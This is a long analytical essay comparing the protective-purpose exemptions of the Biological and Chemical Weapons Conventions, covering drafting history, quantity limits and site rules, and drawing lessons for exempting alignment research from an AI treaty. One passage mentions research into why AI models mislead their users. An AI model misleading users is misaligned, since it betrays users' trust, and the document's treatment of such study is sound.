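# Protective-purpose exemptions in the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and what they imply for exempting alignment research from an AI treaty

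## Two weapons bans that permit defensive research

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) ban two classes of weapon, but they let member states keep and study dangerous germs and poisons in order to defend people against them. This counts as a protective purpose under both treaties. Some proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence would restrict the development of advanced AI systems, and anyone drafting one has to decide whether research on making those systems safe may continue, and under what conditions. The weapons treaties offer decades of experience with a similar exemption, including how states have abused it.

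### A ban without inspectors and a ban with them

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. But the legal scholar Barry de Vries explains in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) that states attached reservations which in effect reduced the Protocol to a ban on using biological weapons first. It also did not ban development or production, so a government could lawfully run a weapons programme as long as it did not start a biological war. Talks on a stronger ban made progress only in the 1960s, helped by the United States' decision to give up its biological weapons unilaterally and Britain's proposal to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones.

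The resulting BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN's disarmament office for governments that have not joined, counts 189 member states. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified the treaty, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither.

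The BWC has no implementing body and no formal verification regime, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. A support unit in Geneva does the administration, and the costs are small. UNODA estimates that Israel's share would be about 12,000 dollars if it joined. Members have agreed to exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects such as their biodefence programmes and high-containment laboratories, but nobody inspects what the reports describe. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

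Governments have tried to fix this by negotiating a verification protocol. Their efforts began in 1991 and broke down in 2001, when the United States blocked the text, according to the Lieber Institute article. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of what older security agreements can teach about AI, attributes the American refusal to concern about proprietary information. BWC members returned to the subject in a working group they created in 2022. De Vries thinks the group is unlikely to agree on recommendations before the 2027 Review Conference, and blames Russian obstruction in particular.

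The chemical treaty took longer to negotiate, twelve years according to UNODA, and is much more extensive. It opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do these things. They must also destroy the chemical weapons they already have. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires each new member to declare its weapons and weapons factories within 30 days, and it set a deadline of ten years from the treaty's entry into force for destroying the weapons.

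The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives those declarations and sends inspectors to verify them. The OPCW reports 193 member states, and NTI lists one more that has signed but not ratified and three that have never signed. A conference of all the members elects a 41-seat Executive Council, and a Director-General runs the organisation from day to day. OPCW inspectors make routine visits and can also investigate an alleged violation, including through a challenge inspection, which one member requests on the territory of another. Members can still cheat. Syria used chemical weapons and did not comply with inspections, as Wasil and colleagues record, and it lost some of its rights under the treaty as a result.

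The two treaties have almost the same members and permit defensive work in much the same terms, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. This makes them useful to compare, though the comparison is imperfect because biology is harder to police than chemistry. NTI points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the potential to make biological weapons. Microbes also multiply, so a small sample can become a large one, unlike a small amount of poison. Where the BWC has failed, the causes include both the lack of inspectors and the difficulty of policing biology.

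### Why neither treaty bans the agents outright

Defences against chemical and biological weapons need testing, so a treaty that simply listed the dangerous substances and forbade everyone to have them would obstruct defensive work. Finding out whether a gas mask filter stops a nerve agent eventually requires exposing it to nerve agent. A detector must recognise the real substance and ignore others, such as diesel fumes. Vaccine developers need the pathogen, or at least parts of it, and nobody can be sure an antidote works until it has been tried against the poison. Harmless substitutes are enough for some tests, but someone has to confirm that they behave like the real substance.

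Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down is an example of permitted defensive research. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the government agency that runs it, describes the work in *The truth about Porton Down*. Britain closed its chemical and biological weapons programme in the 1950s, and the site has worked on countermeasures since then. It still makes what Dstl calls "very small quantities" of chemical and biological agents to develop medical countermeasures and test equipment, and disposes of them when it no longer needs them. Dstl lists the respirators that the British armed forces now wear among the products of a century of research there.

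This is the laboratory's own account, from a page written to dispel myths, and the same page acknowledges that much of the work is secret for national security reasons. A government has good reason to hide which agents its masks cannot stop, because an enemy could use them. But when a closed military laboratory makes nerve agent, outsiders have little except the government's word that the purpose is defence.

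A flat ban on the substances themselves would also disrupt the chemical industry and health care. Chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide were all used as weapons in the First World War, and all are now common ingredients in commercial products. Disease-causing microbes are present in every hospital.

Exemptions for protective work also let members defend themselves against states that cheat or stay outside the treaty. Few defence ministries would give up masks and vaccines along with their weapons, because their population's safety would then depend on the honesty of every other government, which the BWC has no inspectors to check. A treaty that permits protection requires less of its members, and it also makes cheating less useful, because an attack on troops with good masks achieves less.

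### The general purpose criterion

Whether either convention bans an agent therefore depends on the purpose for which someone holds it, and not only on what the agent is. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

Tear gas is the clearest example. Police may keep it and use it against a riot at home. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that an army using the same gas as a method of warfare is using a chemical weapon.

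The CWC builds the criterion into its definition of a chemical weapon. Every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient used to make one), counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose that the treaty does not prohibit. Unusually, the treaty lists permitted purposes rather than defining weapons purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, medicine and research, protection against toxic chemicals, and law enforcement. Someone holding a toxic chemical needs to be able to point to one of them. If none fits, the chemical is a weapon, even if it is stored in a drum with no shell or bomb nearby.

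A state cannot justify holding a toxic chemical just by declaring a permitted purpose, because the type and quantity must also fit that purpose. The OPCW calls this the principle of consistency. It provides most of the criterion's practical force, because inspectors can measure a stockpile but cannot observe intentions. A state holding hundreds of tonnes of nerve agent cannot plausibly claim to be testing masks. The check gets weaker as the amounts shrink, since a few grams could be for testing a filter or equally for early research in a weapons programme.

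The CWC also lists specific chemicals in schedules, but these determine what members must declare and what inspectors examine, not what the treaty bans. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, so a treaty that banned only listed chemicals would not have covered its use in the attack on the Syrian town of Douma. Under the general purpose criterion, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains, chlorine is a chemical weapon when someone releases it as a method of warfare or in any other deliberate act meant to harm or kill. The criterion also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The BWC takes the same approach to biological agents and toxins, and the Lieber Institute article credits this broad wording with keeping the treaty applicable to technologies that did not exist in 1972.

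### The same problem in an AI treaty

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. For instance, they investigate why a model misleads its users, how to detect this, and which training methods make it less likely. This work involves training new models and retraining existing ones with altered methods. Researchers sometimes need a model about as capable as the systems they are worried about, because a weaker one may not show the behaviour they are studying.

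A treaty to restrain AI development could easily hinder alignment research. It might cap the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), or forbid research into more powerful training methods, or both. A cap that stops a company from building a dangerous system also stops a safety team from training a test model of the same size. A ban on certain research would also cover alignment experiments that resemble the forbidden kind, as they often would. If the reason for the treaty is that nobody yet knows how to align very capable systems, halting alignment research removes the most obvious route to lifting the restrictions. The natural remedy is a carve-out, a provision that permits a stated activity the general ban would otherwise cover.

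The case against a broad exemption is that alignment research often has a capability effect, meaning that research done for another reason makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback was developed largely as an alignment technique. People compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. The technique also helped turn erratic text predictors into assistants that companies could sell.

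A better gas mask may help an army that intends to use gas, because its own soldiers can then fight in the contaminated area, but it does not make nerve agent more lethal or help anyone produce it. The main worry with chemical defence is therefore that a government will falsely describe its work as protective. An AI treaty would face that worry too, since a company or ministry that wanted to keep building AI systems could relabel its work as alignment. Unlike chemical defence, however, alignment research can make the next system more powerful even when the researchers are sincere and do exactly what the exemption allows. A test based only on purpose would still permit that research.

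Writers on AI governance have drawn on the two conventions before, but mostly to answer other questions. Wasil and colleagues compared the purposes, core powers, governance structures and cases of non-compliance of five security arrangements, including the BWC and the work of the OPCW. Their first lesson is that an AI agreement will probably need effective verification, and they use the BWC as their cautionary example. The lesson also applies to exemptions, which are of little use if nobody can tell whether their users stay within them. But none of the comparison's four headings is exemptions for defensive research, so a drafter who wanted a model for an alignment exemption would have to look at how the conventions themselves handle protective work.

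An exemption for protective research has four parts. The first is a permitted purpose. Both conventions specify one, and an AI treaty would need to define what counts as alignment research and who decides. The second is a limit on amount and place. The CWC sets numerical ceilings for the most dangerous chemicals and confines most of their permitted production to one small site per state, whereas the BWC requires only that types and quantities have a peaceful justification. The nearest counterparts for AI would be a ceiling on FLOP and a list of approved computing sites. The third is a duty to declare the exempt work to other states, which is binding under the CWC and much looser under the BWC. The fourth is inspection. OPCW inspectors can visit a declared site that makes the most dangerous chemicals for protective purposes and compare its stocks with its records, but no inspectorate exists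 to do the same at a biodefence laboratory.

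## What the Biological Weapons Convention permits as protective

The BWC's exemption for protective work is part of one sentence in Article I. Members promise "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" the items listed in two numbered paragraphs. One covers germs and toxins (poisons that living things produce) "of types and in quantities" for which there is "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The other covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery, and has no exemption for protection.

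The law professor Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological…* (2021), points out that the treaty's fifteen articles together are barely half as long as one article of the CWC. Much of the treaty depends on Article I, because members must destroy whatever it bans or divert it to peaceful use, may not pass it to anyone, and must prohibit it at home. So if Article I permits a germ, a laboratory may keep it or send it to a colleague abroad.

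### Type, quantity and justification

The treaty does not list forbidden agents. Most natural pathogens are of a type that doctors or vaccine makers can justify holding. An organism altered purely to make it a better weapon would be hard to justify in any quantity.

Because the BWC has no list of agents, members can disagree about what counts as one. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of having released a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from a crop-spraying plane in October 1996. Denmark and the Netherlands responded that the BWC does not cover insects, according to *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025). Jenni Rissanen's *The Biological Weapons Convention* describes the formal consultation that followed, on which twelve members submitted reports. Their conclusions about the evidence did not settle whether the BWC covers insects. Nine found that the evidence did not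 support Cuba's accusation, and China and Vietnam thought no definite conclusion was possible.

Even an agent of an acceptable type is illegal if a state holds more of it than its purpose requires. But the treaty sets no numerical limit for any agent. A limit would be of little use for germs, which multiply, but more useful for toxins, which do not. The permitted quantity therefore depends entirely on the purpose, so a vaccine factory can justify larger volumes than a laboratory testing mask filters. Bijl and colleagues suggest that a scientific advisory body, which BWC members are discussing, could work out what amounts are reasonable to store, but this has not happened in the fifty years since the treaty took effect.

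The sensible reading of "of types and in quantities" is that a stock is legal only if both its type and its quantity are justified. Read very literally, the phrase might mean that an agent is illegal only if neither is justified. A state could then keep any amount of any germ that has a medical use, and the word "quantities" would have almost no effect.

Article I requires a government to justify the agents themselves, so good intentions are not enough. An outsider could in principle compare a stock with the project it supposedly serves without knowing what anyone intends. But the treaty doesn't assign anyone to do this, so each government initially judges its own stocks.

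### From the British draft to the treaty

The wording about types and quantities came from Britain. Fred Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, presented a draft convention in Geneva on 10 July 1969. The UK Parliament's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* records his answer to the House of Commons the same day, in which he said the convention would ban production and possession as well as use. The negotiating body in Geneva, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1969), annexed the draft to its report to the United Nations. The draft differed from the eventual treaty in ways that affect the exemption.

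| | British draft, July 1969 | US and Soviet drafts, August 1971 | Treaty, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can justify holding an agent | An "independent peaceful justification", for prophylactic or other purposes | Prophylactic or other peaceful purposes | Prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes |
| Toxins | Not named | Named | Named, "whatever their origin or method of production" |
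| "Never in any circumstances" | Applies to use | Absent | Applies to development, production and possession |
| Research | Ban on research aimed at producing forbidden items | Not named | Not named |
| Equipment | Ban if its purpose is to help hostile use | Ban if its design is for hostile use | Ban if its design is for hostile use |

The Soviet Union and its allies had a rival draft, which banned chemical and biological "weapons" together without defining them. James Leonard, the chief American negotiator, attacked it in an August 1970 speech, recorded in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Ninety-First Meeting* (1970). He asked whether a state could stockpile unlimited mustard gas under the Soviet text as long as it had not yet put any into shells. He recalled that the chlorine used at Ypres came out of ordinary industrial containers.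 His examples were chemical, but the Soviet draft would have left the same gap for biological agents. The British formula avoided it by restricting the agents as well as the munitions.

Sweden proposed adding toxins to the draft convention in April 1970, the United States submitted an amendment in June, and Britain accepted it in July, as NZPA-Reuter's *Germ Warfare Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment* reported at the time. Some definitions of biological weapons then in use would not have covered toxins. Tuzmukhamedov cites one, from a 1970 World Health Organization report, that included only agents that multiply inside the victim.

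The Soviet Union dropped its insistence on a joint treaty in March 1971, and on 5 August it and the United States submitted identical texts. The word "protective" does not appear in the August text as published by the State Department's Office of the Historian in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*. It was probably added in a revised draft that twelve delegations, including the American, British and Soviet ones, submitted on 28 September, according to *United Nations: Draft Convention on the Prohibition of Bacteriological Weapons* (1971). The text that the UN General Assembly approved on 16 December, by 110 votes to none with one abstention, contains the word.

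### Masks and vaccines, but no deterrent

The treaty does not define "prophylactic" or "protective". Tuzmukhamedov suggests that together they may cover medical and sanitary work, including vaccines, antidotes and treatment, as well as the design of protective clothing, filters and purification systems. Diagnosis belongs with the medical work. Detectors and decontamination equipment belong with the protective equipment, since they also limit the harm from an attack without harming the attacker.

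Under the August draft, an army that kept a pathogen to test its masks would have had to argue that military preparation was a "peaceful" purpose. The added word makes that argument unnecessary. Tuzmukhamedov is not certain that defence against banned weapons counts as peaceful, but concludes that the BWC does not prohibit it either way. Article I also does not exclude military laboratories, because it limits the purposes for which an agent may be held and does not restrict who may hold it.

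The convention's wording also weighs against calling a stock of germs protective on the grounds that it deters attack, as nuclear powers say of their warheads. The phrase "other peaceful purposes" implies that protective purposes must be peaceful too, and threatening to spread disease is hard to describe as peaceful. Tuzmukhamedov reads "never in any circumstances" as giving up reciprocity, so that even a state whose enemy has used biological weapons may not acquire or use its own. This rules out the retaliation that many governments had reserved the right to carry out under the Geneva Protocol. A deterrent would also need a means of delivery, which the treaty does not permit.

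The American negotiators had little reason to want an exception for deterrence. Leonard told the conference that biological weapons act too slowly to be of much use for retaliation or deterrence. He took a different view of chemical weapons, which work at once and, in the American view, could deter an enemy from using its own. The United States therefore gave up comparatively little by making the biological ban unconditional, and the exemption for defence did not have to allow a stockpile for deterrence.

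### How much justification is enough

Article I bans agents that have "no justification", which is a low bar if read literally. Suppose a state holds a large store of a pathogen and runs a small vaccine project that uses a little of it. On a permissive reading, the store is legal because it has some justification. The treaty could have required that a stock be necessary for the project or proportionate to it, but it contains neither word. The drafting history slightly supports this reading. Britain's original text required an "independent" peaceful justification, which seems to mean one that would hold even without a weapons programme, but the word had been dropped by August 1971.

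The general rules for reading treaties count against letting a token vaccine study legalise a stockpile. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, reading its words in context and in the light of its object and purpose. The BWC's preamble, reprinted by the National Academies Press, says that members want "to exclude completely the possibility" of anyone using biological agents as weapons. Any competent laboratory can think of a vaccine study, so if a token one were enough, Article I would ban almost nothing, which is unlikely to be what states intended after years of negotiation.

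The wording of Article I also supports the stricter reading. It bans quantities that have no justification, so a vaccine project justifies only the amount it can use, not the rest of the stockpile. The deletion of "independent" need not count against this reading, because drafters also delete words that are redundant. Under the Vienna Convention, drafting history is only a supplementary aid to interpretation.

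The stricter reading is the better one legally. Under it, a token vaccine study does not excuse a stockpile. In practice it helps less than it should, because it only works on a state whose stocks and projects are known. In 2022 Russia told the UN Security Council that it had evidence of American-backed biological weapons programmes in Ukraine. Other governments called the claim disinformation. Bijl and colleagues use the episode to show how a definition based on intent, with nobody to verify it, leaves states trading accusations.

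### Research and delivery devices

Article I prohibits development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention, but does not mention research. Britain had wanted to ban research aimed at producing forbidden agents or equipment, but that ban had disappeared by the August 1971 draft and did not return.

Article I does not mention research, but most biological research needs a physical sample, and a scientist who obtains or grows one has acquired or produced an agent, which must be justified like any other. The omission matters more for work that involves no sample, such as a paper study or a computer model of how an outbreak would spread. A government can do such work for defensive or offensive reasons without obviously breaking Article I. At some point the work becomes weapons development, but the treaty does not define that point. An AI treaty that copied the distinction between research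 and development would have to classify experimental training runs, which may well be both.

The paragraph on weapons is stricter because it does not contain the words "prophylactic" or "protective", so a government cannot use a vaccine programme to justify a biological bomb. The paragraph bans munitions, delivery devices and other equipment if their makers designed them to spread "such agents or toxins" in armed conflict or for hostile purposes. Tuzmukhamedov notes that "hostile purposes" and "armed conflict" together cover civil wars and violence that falls short of armed conflict.

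Whether the paragraph covers a device therefore depends largely on the word "designed". It does not cover an ordinary crop-spraying plane, like the one in Cuba's complaint, because its makers built it for farms, even though someone could misuse it. A harder case is a laboratory that copies an enemy's device to learn what its own country's defences must withstand. The laboratory could argue that it designed the copy for a test and not for hostile purposes. It could also argue that "such agents" means only those the preceding paragraph prohibits, and that it would use only permitted ones.

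However, a faithful copy of a weapon has a weapon's design, whatever its builder plans to do with it. The drafts also suggest that the exemption was deliberately left out of the paragraph on equipment. Britain's 1969 draft mentioned prophylactic purposes for agents but not for equipment, and negotiators later added "protective" only to the paragraph on agents. American defence projects that became public in 2001 tested this wording.

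### Review conferences and the proposals of 2025

Members have never amended the treaty, but they meet about every five years to review it and adopt a final declaration, which can record how they understand its terms. These declarations matter legally because the Vienna Convention requires interpreters of a treaty to take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning.

The most important of these understandings concerns use. Britain's draft banned it, but the final Article I does not mention it. Rissanen reports that the 1996 conference still declared use a violation, and Tuzmukhamedov lists the sixth and seventh conferences as reaffirming this for any use inconsistent with prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes. As the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises the reasoning, nobody can use a biological weapon without first possessing one.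 In 1996 members also confirmed that Article I covers genetic engineering and anything that results from genome studies, so a new technique does not create a new exemption.

In *Redefining Biological Weapons*, Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) think this is no longer enough. They want members to affirm that a biological agent includes one that harms "inanimate entities", such as microbes that corrode pipelines or eat concrete. They would also add digital systems and computer code to the paragraph on weapons. They worry that the tools for defending against a pathogen designed with AI could also be used to create it, but they would leave the clause about justification unchanged.

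The case for the change to "agent" is weak, because Article I does not mention disease. A concrete-eating microbe stored to wreck a tunnel already has no peaceful justification. The proposal on code would extend the convention to attacks it does not now cover. Borkar and colleagues give the example of the NotPetya malware, which interrupted vaccine production at Merck in 2017 without involving any biological agent. But the new words would go in the paragraph that has no protective exception, so a security researcher who wrote attack code to check whether a DNA synthesis machine was safe would face the same problem as the laboratory with its copied weapon.

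Bijl and colleagues would keep the definition but change how states apply it. They would infer intent from conduct by scoring each facility from 1 (low risk) to 4 on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Holding dangerous agents without a justification counts under technical risk. The average score puts the facility in one of four tiers, and the worst tier could trigger an investigation. Outsiders would at least have something to examine besides a government's word, and nobody would have to prove a hostile plan.

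But averaging the scores is a mistake. A laboratory that scored 4 for technical risk because it held a stock of pathogens it could not justify would still average only 1.75 if its management, paperwork and openness were perfect. That is better than the second tier, which is meant for research that is probably peaceful but somewhat careless. A competent weapons programme might well have excellent safety committees, and an honest biodefence laboratory would lose marks for legitimate secrecy.

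## What the Chemical Weapons Convention permits, and in what amounts

The CWC, unlike the BWC, defines protective purposes. Article II(9)(b) describes them as purposes "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals and against chemical weapons. Because the definition mentions toxic chemicals in general, it covers a fire brigade preparing for a chlorine leak as well as an army preparing for a gas attack.

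The word "directly" counts against keeping a stock for deterrence, as does the BWC's wording. Nerve agent kept as a deterrent protects people only through the threat to use it, and Article I forbids use under any circumstances. The official *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, interprets this ban as ruling out retaliation even against a state that never joined the treaty. The treaty does not specify how directly work must relate to protection. Testing a mask clearly qualifies, but a laboratory that makes a new agent because an enemy might be making it is harder to classify, since the benefit to defence depends on a guess about the enemy.

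For the most dangerous chemicals, the same commentary defines "protective purposes" as determining whether defensive equipment and measures are adequate. Testing a filter with nerve agent clearly qualifies. Training soldiers with live agent qualifies only if it counts as testing a "measure", although the commentary treats training as a protective purpose for toxic chemicals in general. The commentary reflects one government's understanding, which does not bind the other members.

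Article II(9) permits the use of chemicals for peaceful purposes, protection, law enforcement, and military purposes that do not depend on toxicity, such as fuels and lubricants. For most chemicals, the only limit on amount is that it must be consistent with a permitted purpose. The treaty sets numerical limits only for Schedule 1 chemicals, which it controls most strictly.

### One tonne per state

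Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin and VX, mustard gases, the toxins ricin and saxitoxin, and some ingredients that are one step away from a finished agent. Members who want to add a chemical have to consider, among other criteria, whether anyone has developed or used it as a weapon, whether its structure resembles that of a listed chemical, and whether it is toxic enough to serve as a weapon. India's National Authority CWC's *Annexure on Chemicals* reproduces these criteria.

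Part VI of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) sets four conditions, all of which a state must meet to have any of these chemicals. It must use them for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It must strictly limit the types and quantities to those it can justify for such purposes. It may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time. And it may acquire no more than one tonne in any year, whether by making the chemicals, importing them or taking them from old weapons stocks.

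These purposes are narrower than those in Article II because they leave out industry, agriculture and law enforcement. A manufacturer therefore may not use a Schedule 1 chemical as a raw material, and the police may not use one on a crowd.

Part VI's wording on quantities is also stricter than the BWC's "no justification", because it permits only quantities that a state can justify. A state that needs 5 kg a year to test masks therefore breaks the treaty if it holds 900 kg, even though that is below the ceiling.

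The two one-tonne limits prevent different kinds of abuse. If the treaty limited only holdings, a state could make a tonne, use it up and make another several times a year, which would keep a large production line running. If it limited only annual acquisition, a state could save a tonne a year and have ten tonnes after a decade. Under both limits, a state that starts the year with 700 kg can add only 300 kg before it has to use or destroy some, and it can acquire no more than 1,000 kg that year, however much it uses.

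Both limits apply to the total of all Schedule 1 chemicals, so 600 kg of mustard gas and 500 kg of sarin together are too much. A kilogram of one chemical counts the same as a kilogram of another, although some are lethal in far smaller doses. The United States proposed a separate category of "ultra-toxic" chemicals, probably toxins such as ricin and saxitoxin, with a production limit of 10 g a year, but Part VI has no such category. The proposal was still undecided at the end of 1989, according to Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a guide to the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute.

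Negotiators were discussing a one-tonne limit by 1983. An American negotiating paper from that year, in the United Nations digital library, proposed that each state's stock of the most lethal chemicals for protective purposes should be as low as possible and never above one tonne. The Soviet position of 1984, reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive, had the same ceiling but applied it to the total for all permitted purposes, including industry and medicine. The treaty is closer to the Soviet version because it limits medical, research and protective stocks to a combined one tonne.

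Neither side's text gives a calculation for the figure, which may have been a round number that both could accept. Each had tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons at the time, and one bulk storage container held about a tonne. The treaty also uses the figure to distinguish chemical weapons production facilities, which their owners must close and destroy, from other plants. A site that can make less than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals a year does not count as such a facility.

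A tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people. The ceiling makes it hard to build an arsenal for a war while claiming a protective purpose, but it does little to prevent an assassination or a terrorist attack, which would require far less agent.

### Where a state may make them

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed early on how much states could produce, but the negotiators argued for years about where states could produce it. Part VI provides for four kinds of site.

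| Kind of site | Permitted purposes | Maximum production per year | Number per state | Declared to the OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility (paragraph 8) | All four | The state's one tonne | One | Yes |
| Other protective site (paragraph 10) | Protective | 10 kg | One | Yes |
| Research, medical or pharmaceutical site (paragraph 11) | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg | No limit | Yes |
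| Laboratory (paragraph 12) | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g | No limit | No |

The state must approve every site except the laboratories. Approval, according to the American commentary, means that the government controls the site by owning or licensing it.

The Convention also limits the equipment in the single small-scale facility. Its production lines may not be set up for continuous operation, no reaction vessel may be larger than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may not total more than 500 litres. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, these limits are meant to make large-scale production difficult in practice, so that other states can be more confident about what the facility is for.

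The negotiators limited the vessels partly because they had trouble defining a plant's production capacity. Technical experts suggested defining it by how much a plant could make in a year, but Bernauer reports that the issue stayed unresolved for several years. An inspector can measure a vessel in minutes, whereas a plant's potential output depends on the process and on how intensively the staff run the plant. Delegations had suggested maximum vessel sizes of 1, 10 and 100 litres, and the treaty adopted the largest. Article II eventually defined production capacity, but the small-scale facility kept its equipment limits. These limits do not restrict annual output by themselves, because the staff can run one batch after another, so the one-tonne ceiling is still necessary.

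Medical and research sites can be as numerous as a state likes, but their output counts towards the tonne. A hundred sites making 10 kg each would use it up. The output of the small laboratories counts too, although the OPCW receives no figures for them. In principle a thousand laboratories making 90 g each would produce 90 kg that no declaration mentions. In practice a government that wanted to cheat would probably find it easier to hide one plant than to coordinate a thousand laboratories. The American commentary defends the omission on the grounds that routine verification of such small amounts is not feasible, and points out that another member can still request a challenge inspection. (A laboratory that made exactly 100 g would fall between two paragraphs, since one covers less than 100 g and the other more.)

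### Why protective production has stricter rules

Part VI gives a university chemist more freedom than a defence scientist. The chemist may make 80 g of a nerve agent for research without anyone telling the OPCW, but the defence scientist may make even one gram for protective purposes only at the small-scale facility or the one other protective site.

The difference goes back to a dispute between the United States and the Soviet bloc. Bernauer describes an American proposal to let approved establishments make laboratory quantities for research, medical or protective purposes. The United States argued that confining all production to a single facility was unrealistic and would interfere with civil industry, especially drug companies. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted no production outside that facility. In 1987 and 1988, they began to accept an exception for nitrogen mustard, a chemical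 weapon that doctors also use to treat cancer. In 1989, the two superpowers agreed that other sites could make small quantities of other Schedule 1 chemicals too.

The exceptions therefore started with medicine and did not automatically extend to protective work. By the end of 1989 the negotiators had dropped a proposal to let sites making between 100 g and 10 kg do protective work, so any protective production above 100 g would have had to take place in the small-scale facility. Below 100 g, they disagreed about whether a state could have one protective laboratory, at most 20 or an unlimited number. The final treaty raised the limit outside the small-scale facility to 10 kg, but only at one site, which the state must declare.

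Treating the two kinds of work differently makes good practical sense. Drug research takes place in many companies, universities and hospitals, and Western governments feared that intrusive inspections would hinder it and expose commercial secrets. Governments do most chemical defence research themselves, often in one or two military laboratories, so concentrating production causes them little difficulty.

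Protective work is also much more useful to someone planning an attack than medical work such as cancer research. A defence laboratory studies how agents get past masks and detectors, and it may answer to the same ministry that would order a chemical attack. Medical work usually leaves evidence outside the laboratory, such as patients and drug sales, while governments tend to keep the results of mask tests secret.

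### A worked example

Suppose a state has no single small-scale facility. In one year its defence ministry wants to make 6 kg of Schedule 1 chemicals to test filters, a drug company wants 2 kg for research, and a university wants 80 g for toxicology.

Paragraph 10 covers the ministry's 6 kg, which it can make at the state's one other protective site. A state may have such a site whether or not it has a small-scale facility. Paragraph 11 covers the drug company's 2 kg, and paragraph 12 covers the university's 80 g as long as it is for research, not protection. The total is 8.08 kg, less than one per cent of the state's one-tonne limit. The state declares the ministry's site and the company's, but not the university's laboratory.

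The university's work might be harder to classify. If the toxicologists want to know how much nerve agent a soldier can survive, so that the army can set its alarms correctly, their purpose is at least partly protective. They would then need to get the 80 g from a site allowed to produce it for protective purposes, even if the experiments were the same. Part VI does not explain how to classify work with two purposes, and a government that wanted to keep a small defence project out of its declarations would have a reason to call it toxicology.

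If a second defence laboratory wanted to make 50 g for protective work, the treaty would forbid it, even though the university makes more than that. Paragraph 12 excludes protective purposes, and the state already has the one protective facility that paragraph 10 allows. The Australian foreign ministry, DFAT, summarises the treaty as requiring states to declare production above 100 g a year. That threshold applies to medical and research production, but not to protective production, which must be declared in any amount.

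The second laboratory can still do its experiments if the existing protective site makes the 50 g and sends it there. That site's output rises to 6.05 kg, well within its limit. This is legal because paragraphs 8 to 12 restrict where a state produces Schedule 1 chemicals, but not where it uses them. Article II defines production as forming a chemical through a reaction, so a laboratory that receives finished agent and passes it through a filter is not producing it.

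The laboratory that uses the agent needs a permitted purpose, and whatever it holds counts towards the one-tonne limit. It does not have to declare itself as a production site, but the supplier's annual declaration should give the recipient, the quantity and the purpose, so the OPCW can learn that the laboratory exists. Countries may add their own controls. Canadian regulations, published by Justice Canada, provide for licences to produce, use, acquire or possess a Schedule 1 chemical. The treaty thus lets many laboratories test masks while only a few sites keep what a weapons programme would need most, the equipment and staff for making the agents.

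If the filter programme grows to 15 kg a year, the state cannot open another protective site for the extra 5 kg. The drug company could legally make another 8 kg for research, but it cannot supply the filter programme because paragraph 11 does not cover protective production. The usual solution would be to set up a single small-scale facility, which could make all 15 kg, or just the extra 5 kg if the state kept its existing site. The state could also spread the work over two years, or import 5 kg from another member, since the 10 kg limit applies to production and not to imports.

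### Changing the rules and the list

Governments must give the OPCW 30 days' notice before moving any Schedule 1 chemical between countries. This rule caused difficulties for medical users of saxitoxin, a poison that some algae produce and that can contaminate shellfish. Laboratories need only tiny samples for diagnostic work, but the notice period was the same for any amount.

Members added paragraph 5bis to Part VI to remove the waiting period for shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes. Governments must still notify the OPCW, but they can do so as late as the time of the transfer. The change took effect on 31 October 1999, two and a half years after the treaty itself. Members then had to put it into their own laws, and the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) names Finland as the first to report having done so. Several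 others were still working on it in January 2000.

The amendment is very narrow. A hospital that needs a few milligrams of ricin still has to wait 30 days, and so does a defence laboratory that wants saxitoxin to calibrate a detector.

On 27 November 2019, members tightened the rules by adding chemicals to Schedule 1 for the first time. They adopted two decisions, one on a proposal from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States and the other on proposals from Russia. The additions, which took effect on 7 June 2020, included Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned people in England in 2018.

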